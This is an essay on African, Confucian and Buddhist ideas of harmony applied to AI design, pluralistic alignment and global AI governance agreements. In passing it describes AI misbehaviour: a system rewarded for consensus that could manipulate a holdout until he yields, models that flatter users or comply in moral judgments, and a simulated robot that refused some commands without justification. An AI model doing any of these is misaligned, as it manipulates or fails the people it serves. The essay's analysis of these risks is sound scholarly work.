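In a chapter of Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), Metz treats machines as tools. If a self-driving car fails to stop for pedestrians, the wrongdoer is whoever put it on the road. Metz therefore asks what people should build. Metz finds that the most common answer among those who write about programming such machines is the utilitarian one, that a machine should do whatever is likely to produce the most well-being in total. This answer is attractive partly because a computer can add up numbers.

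Metz objects that such a machine would violate people's dignity. Suppose a self-driving car is carrying two badly injured passengers who will die unless it runs over a pedestrian on the way to the hospital. The car should not run over the pedestrian, even though two lives outweigh one. African thinkers have attributed this dignity to a life force that comes from God or to people's place in a network of relationships, but the objection holds on either explanation.

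Maximizing total welfare can also mean harming a whole people. If foreign powers enslaved a small African nation to mine its minerals, and enough foreigners benefited, a utilitarian weapon would fight for the enslavers. In a fire, a utilitarian household robot might save a healthy young visitor rather than the owner's sick old mother, whereas many African ethicists would put family first.

Metz's last objection is that utilitarianism sometimes forbids self-sacrifice, though people more often complain that it demands too much. If a hungry mother would benefit slightly more from the only meal than her hungry son would, utilitarianism tells her to eat it because that produces more total benefit. Metz thinks she may give it to him, and that a parent may likewise set a care robot to rescue a sick child first.

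Utilitarians can reply that enslaving people and running them over have terrible long-term effects. Metz answers a similar reply by asking what would be right if those effects did not occur. That is a fair question in philosophy, but an engineer can seldom be sure that they won't occur. As Metz says, Kantians would accept the points about dignity and self-sacrifice, so the arguments about peoples and families are more distinctive. Confucians would welcome the argument about families.

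"Family first" is also the hardest of these ideas to build into a machine that serves the public. Metz suggests that a doctor who has programmed a robot to nurse a long-standing patient should not let it leave that patient for another doctor's patient whose needs are slightly greater. That seems right if the doctor has already made a promise. But a hospital that ran all its robots this way would favor people with well-connected doctors, and a city that did so would be practicing nepotism. Metz gives reasons against one rule but doesn't supply the alternative that a programmer would need.

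### Water for three households

An invented example shows what that other rule would have to include. An AI system can follow one of three plans to divide water among three households. The numbers measure how much each household benefits, including any pleasure the household takes in being consulted.

| Plan | Benefits | Total | Worst-off household | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | 21 | 1 | The system |
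| B | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 | The households together |
| C | 7, 7, 7 | 21 | 7 | The system |

Maximizing the total benefit leaves A and C tied, while doing the most for the worst-off household selects C. C gives every household more than B does, so no rule based only on benefits, with more counted as better, can select B. To select B, a rule must give weight to the relationship among the households as they settle their shares together, apart from anything they gain from it.

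A designer could add a bonus for joint decisions. If the system maximizes the total, the bonus must be more than 3, or more than 1 per household, for it to choose B. If the system prioritizes the worst-off, a bonus of just over 1 is enough. Neither the *Analects* nor the saying about persons specifies this number. The bonus also needs a limit, since few people would defend a joint decision that left everyone thirsty.

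B may seem perverse, because all three families could have more water under C. The system can often avoid the choice by showing the families C and letting them adopt it, so that they get 7 each and still decide together. The conflict remains only if they have seen C and rejected it, perhaps because they would have to open and close their taps on the system's instructions. Somebody must then either impose C on the families for their own good or let them have less water.

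A liberal could also defend B by arguing that people have a right to a say in how they share water. If all three families waived that right and asked the system to decide, the liberal would have no objection to C, but a follower of Metz might still regret that the neighbors no longer had a reason to talk. The harmony traditions would not all choose B. Wiredu would want every family to agree, while many traditional Confucians would accept C from a wise and benevolent official.

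Measuring the water is easy, but the designer must also measure whether the families really decided together. She could record who came to the meeting, who spoke, whether a plan changed after someone objected, and whether a family could refuse without losing water. She would have to keep checking, because a fair arrangement can become unfair. Even then, the poorest family may have agreed only because its members work for the richest. And if she rewards the system for reaching agreement, it may learn to leave out plans that start arguments, or to message the last objector every day until he gives in.

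*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that training on people's preferences cannot represent relational obligations, because these obligations are not preferences and build up over a long relationship. "Cannot" seems too strong. People could judge a year of the system's decisions instead of one at a time, although this would be slow and expensive, and the families would have to live with the system's mistakes in the meantime.

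### How language models get their values

Developers mostly shape a language model's values through human feedback, written principles or both. Nobody sets a bonus for harmony by hand. With human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. With written principles, often called a constitution, the model criticizes and revises its own drafts against the text, and is then trained on the results. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026), which compares four models, treats Meta's Llama 3.3 as an example of human feedback and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as an example of a constitution.

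Human feedback usually pools many people's preferences, so it may give a model one consensus set of values, as *Whose Alignment?* (2026) points out. If 60 raters want a young woman to consult her parents about a job and 40 don't, training may treat the 40 as noise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that such disagreement is information a model should preserve. It calls this aim pluralistic alignment, which means making AI models serve people with different values rather than fit one average set, and distinguishes three forms.

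Suppose a woman asks a model whether to tell her husband's parents about a genetic test result.

- **Overton pluralism:** The model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** The model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone has chosen, such as ubuntu.
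- **Distributional pluralism:** The model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. If 55 per cent of people in her country favor telling, it advises her to tell 55 times out of 100.

Each form of pluralism has a problem that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. If a model presents every reasonable answer, someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and including too many may make bad ones seem respectable. If it answers from a perspective as broad as "ubuntu", it can easily produce stereotypes, and followers of ubuntu disagree about this question themselves. If it matches the opinions of a population, someone must choose the population, and the model will reproduce its harmful opinions too. Matching is useful for predicting a survey, but it is little help to a woman who wants advice, because her answer would be drawn at random.

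*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to offer several perspectives. An earlier system needed a group of community-specific models to do this, plus another model to summarize their outputs. Steering is a popular way to fit models to particular cultures, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

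These forms are useful, but none of them amounts to harmony. If the three households each consulted a steerable model, each might get advice it liked, but they would still have no plan for the water. An Overton model would present their views side by side, much as Laozi's two countries lived side by side. Harmony begins when one family changes what it wants after hearing from another, and a model could help by carrying objections between them.

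It would be hard to tell from the outcome whether a machine had acted on harmony. *Whose Alignment?* reports that in one domain, models were about equally accurate in their final decisions even though they varied widely in how closely they followed an organization's way of deciding. A tester who looked only at the liters each household received would have the same difficulty.

### Confucian, Buddhist and ubuntu models

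Several recent projects try to give models values from Asian traditions, but their tests still bear little resemblance to the case of the three households. *PICACO* (2025) steers existing models through prompt instructions, and "Confucianism" is one of its targets. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo completes a sentence about compassion by saying that this approach "promotes harmony in all my relationships". The completion scored 10 for benevolence, 6 each for conformity and security, and 3 for tradition. This tests whether a model can write an edifying sentence. Conformity is also a doubtful measure of Confucianism, because Ju would have scored very well on it.

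Checking whether a model agrees with a tradition's statements is not a much better test. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes models trained on constitutions for rival ethical theories. Three models trained on virtue ethics, the family of theories in which Liu places Confucius, agreed with 90 to 95 per cent of 100 statements typical of virtue ethicists. A model trained on duty-based ethics agreed with 96 per cent of the same statements.

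*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a more ambitious approach based on four principles drawn largely from Buddhism. "Mindfulness" would make a system monitor its own reasoning. "Emptiness" would stop it from holding any goal as fixed, "non-duality" would stop it from seeing a basic divide between itself and others, and "boundless care" would make it want to relieve all suffering. Developers could build these principles into a model's architecture, write them into a "wisdom charter" for it to follow, or reward it for reasoning that displays them.

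A model might follow the charter's wording but miss its point, as the proposal acknowledges. Rewarding the reasoning has the same weakness, because a model could learn merely to sound contemplative. The proposal cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which stopped during a mathematics problem to rethink its approach, as early evidence that mindfulness can emerge by itself. But students also stop to rethink their approach to a problem, and this isn't usually taken as a sign of mindfulness.

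Non-duality also fits badly with harmony as Chenyang Li describes it, which requires at least two different parties. A system that treated the three households and itself as one whole would have little reason to let them argue, and might impose C out of boundless care. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* keeps the distinction between self and others for practical purposes, so this outcome is a risk but isn't inevitable.

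In *Toward Contemplative LLM*, Sprigler (2026) offers a framework for testing whether contemplative principles improve models' answers in mental health conversations, and leaves moral reasoning and decision-making for later. Mental health conversations are a good place to begin because a distressed person may need to be both comforted and contradicted in the same conversation.

Researchers have so far written more about ubuntu than they have tested whether models act on it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) draws on the ubuntu literature to treat trust in AI as a moral relationship. A test for ubuntu could use the case of the market trader whose loan the bank refused, and check whether a model, after correctly explaining the refusal, looked for another way to help her.

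### Would it just flatter people?

A model trained for harmony could easily become another Ju. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and developers call those answers harmonious, training will produce agreement. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) is about models that comply in moral judgments whether or not they should, so the danger isn't limited to Asian values. But calling this agreement "harmony" could lead people to mistake a fault for a virtue.

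Confucians can answer that *he* requires correction, and that flattery is *tong*. Liu reads loyalty in the *Analects* as offering a ruler counsel rather than obeying him blindly, and under the humanity rule, a robot must refuse immoral requests. In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, Zhu, Williams and Jackson (2020) go further and make a Confucian case for robots that rebuke people. They draw on evidence that a robot's response to bad behavior can change what people regard as acceptable. If so, a robot that politely ignores a cruel joke may make such jokes seem more acceptable.

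Liu's own rules could also discourage a robot from objecting, though. The rules on humility and respect are meant to rule out robots that are "dismissive, or defiant", and a user who has just been refused may think the robot is both. Konishi's more assertive nurses objected without giving offense, but they knew the doctors and the hospital. A robot that has only the rules may agree to avoid giving offense.

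Some evidence suggests that constant agreement is bad even for trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compared simulated robots that received risky commands. One that always complied acted unsafely 70 per cent of the time and had the lowest trust score, 0.16. One that learned by trial and error when to refuse acted unsafely 0.5 per cent of the time and scored 0.98. However, the simulation itself generated the trust scores. The robot that learned to refuse also did so about 19 times per episode, roughly four times without justification, so a person who had to live with it might switch it off.

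The Confucian reply is right about what *he* means, but it doesn't keep a model from flattery if its developers reward something else. Nor does it help with a version of *wa* based on Article 10, which favors going along with the majority. Developers who want harmony without flattery therefore need to write the duty to correct into the principles, tell raters to reward it, and test for it.

Yanzi's advice to ministers suggests how to test a model for harmony, because it applied to plans the duke rejected as well as plans he liked. Suppose a clinic manager asks a model about a new appointment system. In half the trials she likes a plan with a serious fault, and in the other half she is about to drop a sound one. A model that flatters her fails both kinds of trial, while a model that objects to every plan passes the first kind and fails the second. The manager should then push back, sometimes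 with a new fact and sometimes only with annoyance, and the model should change its advice only in response to the fact.

Even a model that passed could correct the wrong people. Yanzi corrected a duke, who had power over him. A company's robot that tells a warehouse worker what a good employee would do is correcting someone the company has power over. Wen, Kim and colleagues warn that employers could use persuasive robots to encourage overwork. To resemble Yanzi, the robot would have to tell the company when a quota was too high.

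## What kind of global agreement could rest on different traditions?

A rule that workplace robots must report to the company when a quota is too high would do little good if the company could move its warehouses abroad. Other governments would have to accept the rule too, perhaps for very different reasons. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed four kinds of agreement for such cases.

| Kind of agreement | What the parties share | What they can go on disputing |
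|---|---|---|
| Overlapping consensus | Principles that each supports on moral grounds of its own | Why the principles are right |
| Practical agreement | Particular rules | The principles behind the rules |
| Harmony as a common value | A basic value | How to apply it |
| Continuing dialogue | A way of talking to one another | Everything else, at least at first |

The widower's companion robot is a good test because a company might build such a robot in one country and sell it in fifty. Suppose governments are considering two rules. Under the disclosure rule, the robot must make clear to its owner that it is a machine and what it records. Under the privacy rule, nobody may read its daily report without the owner's permission.

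### The same rule for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls set out the idea of overlapping consensus, in which each side has a moral reason to keep a rule and would keep it even if it could get away with breaking it. He contrasted this with a truce. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe sometimes tolerated each other because neither could win, so toleration was in danger as soon as one side grew stronger.

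Rawls was thinking of citizens in a single democracy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he proposed a shorter list of human rights for relations between peoples and accepted some hierarchical societies as members in good standing, provided their officials listened to dissent and replied to it seriously. The minister who defended deleting the nurse's post would not meet that condition.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor applied a similar idea to human rights in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996). He separated a norm from the reasons people give for it and from the legal form that protects it. Reformist Buddhists in Thailand, for example, could support human rights out of a commitment to nonviolence, without accepting a Western view of the individual. Taylor hoped that people who had agreed on norms would then become curious about each other's reasons.

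The disclosure rule fits this model well. A liberal would say the widower can't choose freely if the robot deceives him. A reader of Watsuji would worry about trust, and Metz's principle rules out tricking people. In a talk that Meng (2024) summarizes in *Navigating Latest Trends in AI Ethics*, the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom gives a related, Buddhist-inspired argument that AI systems should explain themselves the way people do. People can't describe what their neurons are doing, but they can say why they think what they think.

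The privacy rule has no such support. Some followers of ubuntu would let the family read the report, as would many people who believe the head of a family should look after everyone in it.

The Confucian bioethicist Ruiping Fan would probably be satisfied with that. According to *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, he thinks universal standards should contain only very basic rights, such as rights against bodily harm and deception, and that regions should work out the rest. Disclosure would then be a global rule, while each region would set its own rules on privacy. But surveys find that people differ a great deal within countries, so the old man who wants his report kept private may live in a region where most people disagree with him.

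Pak-Hang Wong objected in 2009 that norms with many justifications might end up with too little content to require anything. Defenders reply that a norm with several justifications is more secure because it can survive the loss of one. Each side is right about some norms. The disclosure rule is specific enough for an inspector to check, but "respect human dignity" is not. Coeckelbergh points out that people have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for older people.

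### Rules without shared principles

Some researchers in AI governance favor a more limited agreement, in which governments agree on particular rules where they can without having to agree on the principles behind them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement" and thinks courts depend on it. For example, two judges can agree that a driver was careless even if they disagree about the purpose of the law.

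These researchers also think that misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust between East Asia and the West than people suppose. China's 2017 plan for AI aimed to make the country a leading center of AI innovation by 2030. Some English translations changed this to *the* leading center, and Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the industry. China's social credit system was a patchwork of separate schemes, but many Westerners believed it gave every citizen a single score. Fewer had heard that Chinese regulators had banned more than a hundred apps for misusing personal data.

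Better translations would help and would cost little. But they would not end the rivalry, because two governments can understand each other perfectly and still compete for the same chips. The researchers accept that deep disagreements remain, for instance over what individuals owe the state. They would concentrate on cases where countries can't easily follow separate approaches, such as AI weapons that might escalate a conflict, or products that cross borders.

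The robot is one of those products. A practical agreement might require an off switch, a log of everyone who opens the daily report, and a setting for who is allowed to open it. Each country could then choose its own default, and in some countries the widower's son would be able to read the report from the first day. Manufacturers would like this, and governments could probably agree to it in a few meetings, because it leaves the dispute about privacy unresolved.

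Practical agreements also depend on the right countries joining. No country that has nuclear weapons has joined the treaty banning them, although people sometimes cite that treaty as proof that governments can agree without sharing an ethical theory. The agreement to protect the ozone layer is a better precedent because scientists from many countries helped governments see the problem in the same way, and the main producers of the harmful chemicals took part.

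### Harmony as the shared value

Metz comes closest to proposing harmony as a value for the whole world, but argues only that theorists should stop neglecting it. *Harmonizing global ethics in the future* examines three global issues.

Metz doubts that human rights advocates should assume multiparty democracy is the norm, given the African preference for consensus and the Confucian preference for rule by the most able. In foreign relations, harmony rules out isolation as well as aggression. Countries owe one another some positive help, although they may put their own people first. For crimes against humanity, Metz thinks harmony favors reforming offenders and repairing relationships over deterrence or retribution.

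Metz does not discuss AI there, but two of these ideas apply easily to AI, and they require more than most AI principles do. A country that discovered how to stop its models from deceiving people would have a duty to share the method. A company that hid a fault in its robots would have to admit it, compensate the owners and win back their trust, whereas a regulator who cared only about deterrence might only fine the company.

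In Metz's first example, however, African and Confucian ideas of harmony support different kinds of government. If agreeing on harmony doesn't settle who should rule, it is unlikely to settle who should read an old man's report. Liberals would also have to treat as basic a value that many of them consider secondary, which is no fairer than requiring Confucians to treat autonomy as basic.

Jecker, Nie and Ho (2026), in *Bioethics and the World Order*, find a "curious coincidence" between ubuntu and the Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven". They argue that the system of equal sovereign states is changing, and consider what this means for bioethics. *Tianxia* is generous in that it includes everyone, but smaller countries may remember that in imperial China it also had an emperor at the center.

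Politicians already appeal to harmony when they speak abroad. Metz quotes a 2002 speech in which Jiang Zemin, then China's president, told an American audience that harmony without sameness was an important principle and that civilizations could learn from one another. This is a good principle for relations between countries, but governments have been less willing to apply it to citizens who disagree with them.

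### Agreement as a conversation

The remaining proposal is to agree on how to hold the discussion and let common ground emerge from it. Coeckelbergh takes from the religious thinker Raimon Panikkar the view that no culture is complete by itself, and from the American philosopher John Dewey the view that ethics is an ongoing experiment. The resulting agreement could include human rights alongside other values, and countries could interpret a shared baseline differently.

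For the robot, this might mean that countries try different privacy rules and meet after three years to compare the effects on owners and their families. That would be sensible, since nobody yet knows the long-term effects. But the widower needs a rule during those three years. Unless one is fixed in advance, his privacy depends on talks between governments in which he has no part.

In *Lessons from li*, Jecker and Chung (2025) use Confucian ritual to describe how the people who write ethical guidelines should conduct their discussions, whereas Pak-Hang Wong uses it to judge technologies. Jecker and Chung argue that guideline writers should show tolerance, respect and humility in their everyday work together, because that is where others learn whether they are taken seriously. They also object that international guidance on AI in health presents Western values as universal. The World Health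 Organization's 2021 report, for instance, puts protecting autonomy first among its six principles.

They want such guidance to be "pluriversal", meaning that it should draw on several traditions and treat people from each as equally capable of weighing evidence and arguments. They deny that this is relativism, since someone can hold that there are many real values. When values can't be reconciled, they would look for a compromise that reflects more than one tradition.

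*Confucian-inspired global bioethics*, a shorter essay by Jecker and Chung, proposes that the World Health Organization add that people use AI within social relationships and that relationships between humans and AI have value. The first point is true and useful, but the second takes sides in a dispute among Confucians that Jecker and Chung themselves describe. On one reading of Confucian personhood, a robot might become a person through its relationships with people, while on another it can't because it is unable to act with sincerity. A company selling companion robots would welcome the World Health Organization's support for the first reading.

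*On Religious Influence in Bioethics*, a reply to Jecker's earlier work, also criticizes the appeal to civility. It argues that if civility only means treating others with respect, everyone already accepts it, but if it means being polite, it may work against people who have no other way to get a hearing. The minister, for example, could easily call the nurse's post uncivil. Jecker's side has an answer in *Religion Welcome Here*, where civility includes listening with a willingness to change one's mind. By that definition the minister is the uncivil one, but he also decides what the moderation system deletes.

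Younas goes further than either proposal and rejects the idea that cultures are fixed. Because cultures change and borrow from each other, Younas argues, people from different cultures should work out ethical principles together from the beginning, on equal terms, rather than comment on a finished draft. This would address the objection of the Indigenous participants who thought UNESCO had brought them in too late.

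Cultures do change, and this is a useful reply to anyone who claims to know "the" Confucian view of robots. The examples are less convincing. Younas suggests that many traditions have imagined powerful new beings without treating them as a threat to humanity's existence, and that this might make people less anxious about AI. But one of the examples is the Dajjal, the great deceiver of Islamic tradition, who is not a reassuring figure. Another is the dinosaurs, which came and went without a "moral apocalypse", but their extinction limits how much reassurance they offer.

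### What UNESCO tried in 1947

UNESCO ran something like a trial of these ideas when the United Nations began writing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The anthropologist Mark Goodale explains in the *UNESCO Courier* (2018) that Julian Huxley, UNESCO's first director-general, wanted a "single world culture" with its own philosophy, a much more ambitious goal than practical agreement.

In March and April 1947, Huxley and the French philosopher Jacques Havet sent out between 150 and 170 copies of a survey on the philosophical basis of human rights. About 60 people replied, including Mahatma Gandhi. The Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-Shu wrote that Chinese ethics emphasized fulfilling one's duty to one's neighbor more than claiming rights. The British critic Herbert Read doubted that rights existed "on the universal scale" and thought it futile to discuss them until somebody found a cure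 for human aggression.

Eight experts met in Paris that June to assess the replies. Lo was the only one from outside Europe and North America. The experts sent their conclusions to the Commission on Human Rights, which was responsible for the Declaration, but most of its members apparently did not know that UNESCO was conducting a survey. In December the Commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, against distributing the report to member states.

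UNESCO gave a different account. According to a United Nations record, it told the commission that the two organizations' staffs had been in continuous contact and that it had sent an observer to the June drafting session. Both accounts may be true, since officials can correspond for months without delegates noticing.

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain had a more modest aim for UNESCO than Huxley did. In a speech to its second general conference, reprinted in *The Range of Reason*, he argued that people with opposed worldviews could still share convictions about how to act. A Christian and a rationalist might both accept a democratic charter but argue about why it was right. Maritain believed that only his own justification was true and that the argument mattered, but he did not think he could require others to accept his reasons before working with them. His position is close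 to what Rawls, decades later, called overlapping consensus.

Maritain later gave the idea its most famous form. In *Man and the State*, as quoted in the Catholic Herald, people with very different ideologies who have drawn up a list of rights explain, "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why." Maritain placed this exchange at a meeting of UNESCO's French national commission, though writers often connect it with the worldwide survey. It is therefore evidence about opposed ideologies in France, but little evidence about Confucians or Hindus. Maritain's own part in drafting the Declaration was brief, according to *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pallares Yabur, 2018).

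After historians rediscovered the survey in the late 1990s, some people used it against the defenders of "Asian values", as proof that every culture already contained the principles of human rights. Goodale calls this implausible in *Letters to the Contrary*. UNESCO published 30 of the replies in 1949, and Goodale found 22 more in archives, along with some refusals. In one refusal, Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote that the era of general resolutions about liberty was over. Whatever they wrote, 60 invited intellectuals could not have established what the world's cultures believed.

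### P. C. Chang and the word "conscience"

The drafting of the Declaration is better evidence that people from different traditions can agree on a text. P. C. Chang, a Chinese diplomat and educator, was vice-chair of the Commission on Human Rights. An early version of Article 1 described human beings as endowed with reason. Chang thought this left out something equally important, the Confucian virtue of *ren* (仁). He explained it as "two-man-mindedness", or awareness of other people. The drafters added the word "conscience".

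"Conscience" is a poor translation of *ren*, because people usually think of conscience as something each person consults alone, while *ren* concerns how one person responds to another. Few readers of Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights would guess that its second sentence draws on Confucian thought.

Chang's conduct in a later argument may have mattered more. In 1948 some delegates wanted Article 1 to mention God, and the draft already said that people receive reason and conscience "by nature". Chang reminded the delegates that China had a large share of the world's population and that its traditions stressed good manners, propriety and consideration for others. He said he would not ask them to put these in the Declaration, and he hoped they would show the same restraint. The delegates left God out and removed "by nature".

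This was *li* in something like Jecker and Chung's sense. It also produced an overlapping consensus by deliberately leaving room for different interpretations. A Catholic could still believe that conscience came from God, and a Confucian could still read the line as being about *ren*. But this made Chang's own tradition almost invisible. Chang also does not fit a simple contrast between East and West, since he earned his doctorate at Columbia University, where Dewey taught.

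The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. Newly independent countries later took a major part in writing the two human rights covenants of 1966, as Amitav Acharya points out in *The Once and Future Global Ethics* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2025). Acharya describes global ethics as a set of principles with different origins that are similar enough for "a negotiated convergence". The covenants are a stronger example of such convergence than the Declaration, because more of the world took part in negotiating them.

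### Does power decide anyway?

Within a year, the government Chang represented had lost mainland China to the Communists. Skeptics about global ethics think that such events decide nearly everything and that philosophers only help with the wording afterward.

Coeckelbergh supports dialogue but concedes much of the skeptics' case, including that nationalist movements weaken the institutions in which countries talk and that war destroys the trust that talking requires. If moral arguments fail, Coeckelbergh would argue, following the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, that each country has a selfish reason to accept a few minimal rules on AI because having no rules would be worse for all of them.

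A contract of this kind could cover dangers that threaten everyone, such as an AI system that starts a war by mistake. It would not help the widower, whose privacy does not affect any country's survival. It would also be a truce in Rawls's sense, which is a serious weakness when one country might suddenly pull ahead in AI and no longer need the contract. Maritain saw a similar problem in 1947, when he said in the same speech that lasting peace required states to give up absolute sovereignty, and that only pressure from their peoples could make them do it.

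Recent events give the skeptics some support. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. As The Next Web (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

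Cultural difference does not explain that list well. France signed but the United States and China did not, even though the French and American philosophical traditions are much the same. The absence of the two leading AI powers fits the skeptics' view, although some of the leading companies did sign.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). UNESCO's member states took two years to produce a non-binding text. They are unlikely to agree on the foundations of ethics by next November, but they might agree on when to warn each other about a dangerous system, if the United States and China want that too.

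Still, power explains who signs an agreement better than it explains what the agreement contains. China was poor and in the middle of a civil war in 1948, and could not have forced anyone to accept "conscience". Chang got it into the text by suggesting it at the right moment to people willing to listen.

### What UNESCO's member states agreed on

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation is mostly a practical agreement. Delegates bargained over wording without having to explain why their own traditions favored the result. Some governments may have accepted it for deep moral reasons, and others because it was voluntary. The record doesn't show which governments had which reasons, so there is too little evidence to call the whole text an overlapping consensus.

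The other two models fit less well. Governments are unlikely to have adopted harmony as their common value, since the text they approved no longer included the word in the value's name. Dialogue fairly describes the 2020 consultations, but the negotiators had little time for it.

Parts of the Recommendation look like an overlapping consensus, especially the paragraph on solidarity. When the United Kingdom asked at UNESCO where that paragraph came from, the answer was ubuntu, and the paragraph stayed in. The people in Maritain's story, by contrast, could agree only if nobody asked them why.
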